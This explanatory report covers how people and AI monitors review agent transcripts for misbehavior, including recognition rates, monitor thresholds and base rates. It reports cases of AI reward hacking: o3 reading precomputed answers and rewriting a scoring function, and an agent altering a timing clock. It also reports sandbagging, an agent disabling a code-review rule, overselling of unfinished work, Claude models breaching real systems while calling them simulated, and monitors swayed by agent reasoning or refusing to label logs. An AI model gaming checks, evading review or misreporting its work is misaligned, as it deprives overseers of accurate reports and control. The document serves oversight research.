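In Xu's example, an assistant serves many customers. When a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, the assistant gives one that could be the user's own or another customer's. Xu drew the values so that both cases look the same in a single record. Language models monitoring these records stayed at chance, as the formula implies, and lengthening the records from 2 to 64 turns made no difference. Asking the models to imagine a second run in which the other customer's data had changed did not help either. Showing them a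 real second run raised their balanced accuracy to 65.8%, and adding an explicit rule to block the answer if the stated value differed between the two runs raised it to 90.0%.

The monitors also needed to know what to check, even when the evidence was visible. In another test, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in answer to a question about an address. TV was 1, so perfect accuracy was possible, but nine models averaged only 60.9%. When Xu told seven of them to check whether the value was of the right type, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A description of the suspected violation may therefore help a reviewer more than additional steps.

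A second run is useful only if someone can repeat the task under controlled conditions. More often, reviewers have a large collection of existing records and don't know which ones belong together. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes a system for this situation called Meerkat. It groups similar records, then an AI agent searches the groups for a set of records that together violate a rule stated in ordinary language. The agent scores each record by how likely it is to belong to such a set.

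In one test, someone had split a harmful project into six requests that each looked innocent alone, and researchers mixed these with up to 100 times as many harmless requests. The test involved misuse by a person rather than misbehavior by an agent, but it poses the same problem for a reviewer. Random sampling works poorly here because, if six of 600 requests are relevant, a reviewer who reads 30 has a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the six and only a 3% chance of seeing two or more.

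Stein and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when the relevant records come near the top of the ranking. In the largest biology collections, a monitor that scored each record separately had an average precision near 0, while Meerkat reached 0.142. That is far better than the roughly 0.01 expected from a random ranking, but a person following Meerkat's list would still read many harmless records. Meerkat's results also varied between runs. On a hard cybersecurity case, it ranked the records better than chance in one in ten runs at the lowest reasoning effort and five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens.

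Meerkat's advantage was smaller for agents that cheat on programming tests, because a single record often contains enough evidence of cheating. It still found, in 364 records from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, that the developer's software had been giving the agent files with answers. On two tasks, these files contained the exact answers that the test graded. Replacing the results of runs that referred to such files with those of the next-best entry using the same model lowered the success rate from 81.8% to 71.7% and moved the entry from first place to fourteenth.

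### When more context makes judgment worse

A reader with the full record can always ignore most of it and judge one excerpt, so more context can raise the limit in Xu's formula but never lower it. Real readers often fall short of that limit, however, and some do worse when they have more to read.

Length alone can make some monitors unreliable. Yang and colleagues padded records of bank transfers with harmless email and file searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens, then asked seven Claude models to rate each record's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, the models often failed to separate the harmless records from the harmful ones, and some gave the harmless ones higher scores. Having a model first extract the relevant facts restored a gap of more than 1.5 points between harmful and harmless records for most types of violation. But the extraction instructions were tailored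 to each type, so they specified what kind of evidence to look for.

Xu found that, with a second run and the comparison rule available, two of seven monitor models lost up to 39 points of balanced accuracy as the records grew from 2 to 64 turns. The other five stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short records did not predict which models would fail. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so problems may now start at greater lengths. A team that relies on a monitor should still test it on records as long as those it will review.

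Context can also mislead a reader. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and published a malicious software package on a public site. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

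Anthropic later showed each tool output from that run in isolation to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from a real system. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when the model was weighing whether the internet was real.

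One weakness of this comparison is that Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question, whereas the original model commented only when it happened to raise the subject. Another experiment still suggests that context mattered. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model directly whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, but about 15% did by action 250, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

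A reviewer who reads such a record from the beginning sees the same false instruction and the same explanations. This happened to an Anthropic monitor that reads records after the fact. It flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could see the reasoning, which convinced it that the environment was simulated.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. When the internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated third parties, the same monitor caught it only because the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, actions or results. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. A single tool output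 could show that the company was real, but not whether the model had permission to attack it.

Human reviewers could deal with both problems by reading an excerpt in two passes. They would first read only the actions and results and write down what seems to have happened, then read the task and the agent's reasoning. If the second pass makes an apparently harmful act look acceptable, they can check whether the explanation rests on evidence in the record or only on the agent's account. The procedure is untested in people. Anthropic's figures come from known incidents, so they do not show how many harmless actions would look suspicious on the first pass.

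## How often reviewers recognize misbehavior when they see it

The recognition rate, r, is the chance that a reviewer who sees misbehavior recognizes it. The detection formulas so far set r to 1, and any lower value reduces every probability they give.

### Recognition in the detection formula

A randomly drawn item leads to a detection only if it is bad, which has probability p, and the reviewer recognizes it, which has probability r. The two multiply, so

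P(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − pr)^n.

In the running example, a reviewer who reads 50 of 1,000 steps has a 22.7% chance of reading at least one of the five bad ones. If the reviewer recognizes each bad step they read with probability r = 0.6, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 14%. The value 0.6 is an assumption, and the true rate probably varies a lot with the kind of misbehavior.

Reviewers who miss some bad records also need larger samples. If 5% of records are bad and reviewers recognize 60% of the bad ones they see, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 99 records instead of 59. The rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of bad records when reviewers find none, becomes p ≈ 3/(rn), where r is the share of bad records they recognize and n is the number of records they review. At the same 60% recognition rate, finding no bad records in a sample of 300 excludes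 only rates above about 1.7%, not 1%.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer has an independent chance of recognizing each bad item they read. A reviewer who doesn't know a particular trick may miss every instance of it. Suppose a collection contains fifty bad items and a reviewer reads a tenth of the collection. With independent chances and r = 0.6, the detection probability is about 95%. If instead 60% of reviewers always spot this kind of misbehavior and the rest never do, the probability falls to 60%. Splitting the same amount of reading between two reviewers drawn at random from this group, who read different items, raises it to 80%.

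### When to read the same material twice

Two independent readers of the same step will catch misbehavior more often than one. With r = 0.6, at least one of them recognizes a bad step with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. But on the same budget they can cover only 25 steps instead of 50, and the detection probability is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.84)^25 ≈ 10%,

compared with 14% for a single reading of all 50. The second reader adds a detection only where the first one failed, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for each bad step. A bad step that nobody has read yet offers a probability of 0.6. If the two readers tend to miss the same things, the second reading adds even less. A team that wants to find misbehavior should therefore spend its time on unread material while there is any left.

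A second reading is worth the time when a reviewer has made a serious accusation. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are bad, and a reviewer recognizes 60% of these but also wrongly accuses 2% of the harmless ones. That gives six correct accusations and about 20 wrong ones. If a second reader with the same error rates rereads only those 26 records, they would confirm on average 3.6 of the correct accusations and 0.4 of the wrong ones. About 90% of the accusations both readers make would then be correct, up from about 23%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different readers often mistake the same harmless act for a bad one. The second reader would also reject 2.4 real cases on average, so a better-informed third person should examine disagreements.

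A second reading can also help estimate how often reviewers miss bad records. Suppose two people read the same records independently. One finds 12 bad records, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first reader found six of the second reader's 10, which suggests a recognition rate of 60%, while the second found six of the first reader's 12, which suggests 50%. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 bad records. The two readers found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four. This method overstates recognition when some cases are hard for everyone, because both readers will miss them.

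### How far reviewers agree

Studies of agent transcripts usually report how often reviewers agree with each other, because nobody has an independent list of the right answers. Cohen's kappa corrects this rate for chance agreement, which depends on how often each reviewer gives each answer. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement.

People agree most when they judge single actions. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces MisActBench, a collection of 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Three annotators judged whether each action served the user's task. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.84.

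Several features of the design made agreement easier. Annotators saw the task, the whole history, and the screen before and after each action. An experienced annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty areas. Under the guidelines, annotators were to prefer the label "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly help the user. Misaligned actions were also common (44% of the total), and many were blatant, because the researchers had selected runs in which an attack succeeded or had inserted harmful acts themselves.

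Whole runs are harder to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators judged 103 web-browsing runs after practicing on ten others with known answers. They assessed whether a reasonable user would consider the task done (outcome) and how well the agent carried out each part, leaving aside obstacles it could not control (process). An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it fails on outcome but succeeds on process.

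The annotators agreed less on process than on outcome. To judge process, they had to decide which failures were the agent's fault. A reviewer looking for misbehavior has to make a similar judgment, so the process figures are more relevant.

In the study by Smith and colleagues, two participants read the same conversation between AI agents in 53 cases. They gave the same answer to 68% of the yes-or-no questions about what had happened. Participants answered yes about a third of the time, so they would have agreed on about 56% of the questions by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.27.

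| Study | What people judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether one action served the task | Not reported | 0.84 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether a run achieved its goal | 80% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether the agent worked well, yes or no | 73% | 0.45 |
| Rosset and colleagues | The same, from a score with a cutoff | 69% | 0.36 |
| Smith and colleagues | What happened in a conversation | 68% | 0.27 |
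| Smith and colleagues | Whether an automated finding was right | 76% | 0.14 |

The low kappa in the last row overstates how much participants disagreed. They accepted 81% of the automated findings, so two people would often agree by chance, and a modest number of disagreements is enough to lower kappa. The same thing happens when misbehavior is rare and nearly every answer is "harmless." Differences in kappa between studies therefore partly reflect how common each answer was.

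Agreement between readers also doesn't reveal failures that both overlook. After their annotators had given verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them an automated verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure, after seeing in that reasoning something they had missed. Some may have just deferred to the verifier. But an expert on the team also rechecked 30 runs that human annotators of another dataset had marked as successful, and counted eight as failures under the team's guidelines. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but picked a phone screenshot.

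### What makes a judgment hard

Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies because the readers and the material stay the same. Smith and colleagues' participants agreed most on whether an agent had made a threat (kappa 0.39), and less on whether it had argued beyond a neutral presentation of the facts (kappa 0.17). A reader can point to the sentence that contains a threat, but the difference between presenting a case and advocating for it is a matter of degree.

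Vague definitions cause many disagreements. Smith and colleagues examined 48 cases in which participants had rejected the automated scorer's answer. The scorer was wrong in 12, and almost all the other disagreements came from vague definitions. One question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted offers made at any point, while participants stopped counting once the other agent had rejected the proposal. A more precise question would remove such disagreements even if the readers were no more skilled.

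Agreement also falls when reviewers must make finer distinctions. In *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety classified 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the final label 85% of the time on where the risk came from and on what harm resulted, but only 67% of the time on which of 14 kinds of failure had occurred. When five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs in the dataset, they changed only five verdicts of safe or unsafe but 165 of the detailed labels. These reviewers could see the existing labels, so they may have accepted them too readily.

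Gao, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much easier task (*How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, 2026). Two of the researchers classified 20 isolated sentences describing what agents do. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 for ten broad categories and 0.72 for 46 narrower ones. Teams that need consistent verdicts should therefore ask reviewers first whether anything is wrong, and only later what type of misbehavior it is.

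Even with the full record, reviewers can recognize some errors only if they know how the work should be done. For example, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Final Answers* that someone who doesn't know the prescribed procedure can't tell that a step was skipped. Their reviewers had particular trouble with runs where an agent used the wrong tool but still happened to reach the right answer.

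Expertise matters most when the evidence is in code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes OpenAI's model o3 cheating on programming tests. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code instead searched the memory used by running functions for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled a step needed to measure the running time properly.

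A comment in the code described the shortcut, so this case was easy to recognize. METR found that other cases could require familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code. Telling a clever optimization from a trick that works only on the test can take specialist knowledge. METR warned that it might lose confidence in its own manual review as models improve. Its experts also had to decide what counted as cheating. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers that were not available, and METR counted these attempts as cheating.

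These studies do not show how much each difficulty contributes, because no experiment varied them one at a time. They do suggest that a single value of r is misleading, because an untrained reader might recognize nearly all explicit threats but almost no subtle cheating in code.

### When misbehavior is rare

Reviewers in these studies saw bad cases often, which real reviewers seldom do. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated airport baggage screening experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005. The share of targets that observers missed was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did.

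Later experiments found the same effect with simpler images and with professionals. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. Radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and their targets are much rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

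Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading account, in which people who rarely see a target need more evidence before they report one, while their ability to tell targets from other objects barely changes. They may also stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people. If the first account is right, it would help for reviewers to raise concerns on weaker evidence, whereas shorter review sessions would help if the second is right.

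The effect of rarity may not carry over fully to transcripts. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments, including one on road hazards and one on matching faces, in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they were told after each answer whether it was correct. In some tasks where people classified items one at a time without this feedback, rarity instead led them to count milder cases as targets. Transcript reviewers seldom learn whether a verdict of "harmless" was right, so they might miss fewer cases than baggage screeners do but accuse more harmless agents.

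The tasks also differ. An observer in these experiments looks for a known shape and often decides within seconds. A transcript reviewer spends minutes on an excerpt and has to work out what the agent was doing. None of these experiments used transcripts, so the size of any effect on transcript review is unknown. Still, a recognition rate measured on a collection like MisActBench, where almost half the items are bad, could overstate the rate in ordinary review. If r fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the detection probability in the running example would drop from 14% to about 7%.

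### Planting known cases

A team can measure its recognition rate by mixing known cases of misbehavior into what reviewers read, without telling them which ones they are. The share that reviewers identify is an estimate of r. Many countries require a version of this at airports. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, and screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

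Planted cases may also improve recognition. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one part, they added 50 displays that gave feedback, either scattered among the others or in a single block. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

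Other results are less favorable. In earlier experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity more than having two people screen each image.

Planted cases have to resemble the misbehavior that reviewers are meant to find. When Becker and colleagues had students search for two different letters, how much the planted displays helped with each letter depended on how often it appeared in them. Past incidents are a convenient source of planted cases, but someone caught them, so they are probably easier to recognize than incidents that nobody caught, which would make a recognition rate based on them too high.

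Ning and colleagues made new cases by taking a harmless run, choosing a point where an agent might plausibly go wrong, and inserting a harmful act. In one run, the agent extracts subtitles from a user's video as requested and then deletes the video, as if tidying up. The researchers replayed the whole run so that later steps reflected the change, and checked by hand that the result was believable. A review team could do the same, and could also measure how often reviewers make false accusations by inserting harmless acts that look suspicious.

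The main drawback of planted cases is the reading time they take. If one of the five excerpts in the running example is planted, the chance of reading the only truly bad excerpt falls from 5% to 4%. A useful estimate of the recognition rate also requires many planted cases. If a reviewer identifies 12 out of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%. At one planted excerpt per review, these estimates would take 20 and 100 reviews.

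This uncertainty carries over to any claim based on the review. If the reviewer who identified 12 of 20 planted records reads 300 randomly chosen records and finds nothing, the highest misbehavior rate consistent with that result is about 1.7% at the estimated recognition rate, r. Across the confidence interval for r, it ranges from 1.2% to 2.8%. The estimate of r applies only while the planting continues. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, so reviewers may become less alert once the planting stops.

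## Letting a monitor choose what people read

When misbehavior is rare, a random sample is almost all harmless. A monitor can read everything and pass on only what looks suspicious, so people spend the same hours on excerpts more likely to contain misbehavior. How much this helps depends on what misbehavior the monitor can recognize.

### From scores to a reading list

The monitor uses a written description of the behavior to look for to give each item a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 10. The review team can flag every item at or above a chosen threshold, which works even when items arrive one at a time. With a finished batch, the team can instead rank the items by score and read from the top until time runs out.

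Lowering a monitor's flagging threshold catches more of the misbehavior but also flags more harmless items. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples of question answering, code and reasoning. The models differed widely, but missing less misbehavior consistently meant raising more false alarms.

The time available for reading usually determines the monitor's threshold. Because most items are harmless, the number of flags is close to the false positive rate times the number of items, so a team that can read 5% of its items can set the false positive rate at about 5%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that review capacity fixes the false positive rate, and that the team has to accept whatever recall the monitor achieves at that rate.

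### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 excerpts include 20 bad ones, a base rate of 0.2%. A monitor with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags

0.85 × 20 = 17 bad excerpts and 0.05 × 9,980 = 499 harmless ones,

or 516 in total. Its precision is 17/516, or 3.3%.

A reviewer who reads 100 of the flagged excerpts, picked at random, finds at least one bad one with probability

1 − C(499, 100) / C(516, 100) ≈ 98%.

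Reading 100 random excerpts from the full 10,000 gives an 18% chance of finding at least one bad excerpt. The random sample contains 0.2 bad excerpts on average, while the flagged sample contains 3.3. If reviewers recognize only 60% of the misbehavior they read, the chance of finding any falls to about 88% for the flagged sample and 11% for the random one.

A monitor can be very useful even when about 97% of its flags are false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds that an excerpt is bad by the monitor's recall divided by its false positive rate. With a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the odds rise 17-fold, from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30. A reviewer with limited time can therefore expect to find far more bad excerpts by reading flagged ones than by reading a random sample.

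The 98% is the chance of finding at least one bad excerpt. Finding all 17 that the monitor flagged would mean reading all 516 flagged excerpts, which takes 86 hours at ten minutes each. Reading only flagged excerpts would not reveal the three bad ones the monitor missed, or that it missed any. Estimating how many it missed requires reading some unflagged excerpts too.

### Moving the threshold

The next table shows the same 10,000 excerpts at four thresholds. It assumes that the scores of harmless and bad excerpts follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a 5% false positive rate gives 85% recall. Real scores are less regular, so only the general pattern matters.

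| False positive rate | Bad excerpts flagged | Total flags | Precision | Time to read all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 2,015 | 1% | 336 hours |
| 5% | 17 | 516 | 3.3% | 86 hours |
| 1% | 13 | 113 | 11% | 19 hours |
| 0.1% | 7 | 17 | 41% | 3 hours |

Moving the threshold from 5% to 20% catches two more bad excerpts but adds 250 hours of reading. A reviewer with time for 100 excerpts would do best near the 1% threshold. Under these assumptions, the 100 highest-scoring excerpts include about 12 bad ones, compared with 3.3 among 100 picked at random from the longer list.

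This advantage disappears if many items share the top score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* shows that if a share φ of harmless items gets the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least φ. If 5% of the harmless excerpts scored 10 out of 10, even the shortest list would contain at least about 500 excerpts, and the reviewer would have to pick from it at random, as in the worked example. Such ties are a practical concern because METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10.

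How much time false alarms waste also depends on what the monitor scores. With a 5% false positive rate per excerpt, a harmless trajectory of 100 excerpts, as in the running example, gets five false flags on average. If the flags are independent, 99% of harmless trajectories get at least one, so a team that reads the whole trajectory whenever any excerpt is flagged would save almost no time.

In practice, flags tend to cluster, which reduces this effect. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect when an agent is about to leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking actions and flagged 5.5% of the actions in runs where the agent refused to leak. About 24% of its flags were real leaks. If its flags had been independent at the intended rate of 5%, about 69% of runs would have had at least one, but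 59% did. A much stricter threshold flagged 0.1% of actions in the harmless runs but caught only 21% of the leaks.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

With p for the base rate, the precision of a monitor is

p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate].

For the monitor in the example, precision is 94% when half of all items are bad, 26% when 2% are, and 3.3% when 0.2% are. The monitor is equally good in all three cases. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cautions that precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in real use, where bad cases are far rarer.

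*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies false success, where an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. On a set of customer-service tasks, the 10% of runs ranked highest for review by a simple classifier based on the words in each transcript contained 72% of the false successes. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes. If only 0.2% had been, the same classifier's precision would have been under 3%. The strongest language model in the comparison found only 13% of the false successes at the same flag rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 17%. Reading a random tenth of the runs would find 10% of the false successes on average, so the model may have been no better than chance. Before relying on a monitor, a team should therefore compare it with random selection at the number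 of items the team can read.

### METR's labeled transcripts

METR was already using monitors in its own evaluations but found it had no reliable data for testing them. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. MALT focuses on reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

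METR found the 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking at runs with unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. A person reviewed each example before METR included it. METR found no natural sandbagging, so it instructed a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to sandbag, for instance by sabotaging its own work. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model remove the mentions to make the runs look spontaneous. METR checked 100 runs and found no wrong edits. The collection has 1,505 prompted runs.

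People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found one of the labeled behaviors in 1,676 and nothing wrong in 1,014. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are harmless but estimates that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. It tested monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

The monitors read each transcript in chunks, each starting with the transcript's first five messages so that the monitor could see the task. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

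METR warns that the estimates are noisy because there are few natural examples. If the 87% is based on the 103 natural cases, its margin of error is about plus or minus six or seven percentage points. METR also warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that a model that tried harder to hide its intentions might be harder to catch. Some sandbagging may be impossible to detect in a transcript because it looks just like the work of a weaker model. METR therefore considers good results on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

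METR was less likely to find natural cases of reward hacking that produced an ordinary score and contained none of its search terms. Those cases are probably also harder for a monitor to catch, so a monitor's recall on MALT may overstate its recall on everything agents do.

METR also warns against treating the share of bad transcripts as a base rate. More than 60% of the reviewed transcripts contain a labeled behavior. A monitor that caught 80% of these and flagged 5% of the harmless ones would have 96% precision. The monitor in the worked example has almost the same error rates but 3.3% precision.

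### A rerun with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging.

All the monitors caught OpenAI's o3 cheating in one case where it had to build a system for solving programming problems. The agent noticed that its code shared a software library with the grader, and it changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. It also described the plan in its reasoning.

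OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the rerun, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so newer models can't explain the rise from 87% to 98%. The rerun may have used a different selection of transcripts, since METR made only part of MALT public, and that might explain the rise. Sandbagging remained about as hard to detect as before.

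The summary also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would produce this ratio if about 3% of runs were bad. If only 0.2% of runs were bad, the same monitor would produce about 25 false alarms for every real catch.

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to review. They concluded that the monitors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is.

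Their conclusion about prevalence holds only when misbehavior is fairly common. Someone who knows a monitor's error rates can correct the share of items it flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

In the worked example, this gives (0.0516 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.2%, which is correct. But if the true false positive rate were 4.9% and the team still assumed 5%, the monitor would flag 5.06% of items, and the estimate would fall to less than half the true value. A test on 1,014 harmless transcripts, the number in MALT, measures a 5% false positive rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points. That is precise enough if 10% of items are bad, since the estimate would be off by about 1.5 points at most, but it is useless if only 0.2% are bad. For rare misbehavior, people have to check the flags and count the real cases.

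In the rerun, two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to make the comparison fair. A team has to decide how to handle items its monitor refuses to label. Treating them as harmless would be risky, because a model is probably most likely to refuse records of hacking or deception.

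### Misbehavior in real coding sessions

MALT's transcripts come from tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Transluce, the research organization that ran the study, took some of the sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from its own work.

The study looked for overselling, which means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the record supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that required a review before its code could be merged into a project's main version. It merged the code, which then went live automatically, and switched the rule back on.

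The researchers first had a model turn their description of each behavior into a detailed rubric, then rewrote the rubrics by hand where necessary. They ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked cases that the monitor had marked as severe, and revised the rubrics to fix mistakes. They also compared the results with a small set of human-labeled transcripts. Next, a second model wrote the strongest argument for innocence in each severe case and decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 then applied the finished rubrics.

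| Collection | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The headline rate of around 2% for each behavior therefore applies only to the public sessions. One user's sessions contained almost half of the severe monitor evasion in that set, possibly because that user had written explicit code review rules that an agent could break. Cases from all other users make up only about 1% of the public sessions. Many sessions involved no review, so the agent had nothing to evade.

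The researchers tried especially hard to avoid false positives, which makes sense when measuring a low rate. If 2% of sessions are bad, a 1% false positive rate would raise the measured rate to almost 3%. But checking flagged cases does not reveal the cases a rubric missed, and a second model that can only overturn severe verdicts cannot add them. A random set of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, so it offered little chance to notice misses. Zhang reports that omissions were particularly hard to detect, such as when an agent calls its work ready without having started a required review. The true rates could therefore be higher than the measured ones.

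### Shared blind spots

Like human reviewers, monitors can miss every instance of a trick they don't recognize. If all 20 bad excerpts in the worked example involve such a trick, the monitor will flag none of them, and someone who reads every flagged excerpt will still see none of them. A random sample of 100 excerpts would still have an 18% chance of including at least one.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a language model's verdicts with human review in a commercial system whose agents carry out transactions over several turns. The model had low recall, which gives the paper its title. The paper explains the misses by separating defects visible within a single turn from those that depend on earlier turns. Stein and colleagues similarly found that monitors scoring each record alone miss misbehavior that appears only across several records.

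Asking the same model again may not help. *Catching One in Five* cites a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues in which language models found far fewer errors than people did, and combining repeated answers from the same model brought no improvement. Those models are now old, but repetition still removes only random mistakes, not the ones a model makes every time.

A monitor's explanation can also lead reviewers to miss what the monitor missed. In one MALT run, an agent had to make a program faster and instead changed the clock that the scoring code used, so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with any timers. A reviewer who read only this explanation would have found its specific detail reassuring.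 People testing a monitor need to read the transcript before the monitor's reasons.

A monitor from the same company as the agent might share the agent's blind spots or rate it too leniently. Hall and Thompson have begun to study this but have not yet reported results.

### When the agent's reasoning persuades the monitor

An agent's written reasoning often helps a monitor, as the sandbagging results in MALT show, but it can also lead the monitor to repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions.

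Flagging 1% of almost 1,900 actions would still produce about 19 flags. But at a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless run of the same length would produce about as many, so the number of flags would not make this run stand out. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

Anthropic also tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs and can block it. The two systems had different weaknesses.

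| Incident | Offline monitor, with reasoning visible | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have caught the incident, but only because the model described the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

At least one of the two systems would have responded strongly to the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents. The third case is less reassuring, because detection depended on the model's admission. Anthropic suggests that auto mode did poorly there because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block.

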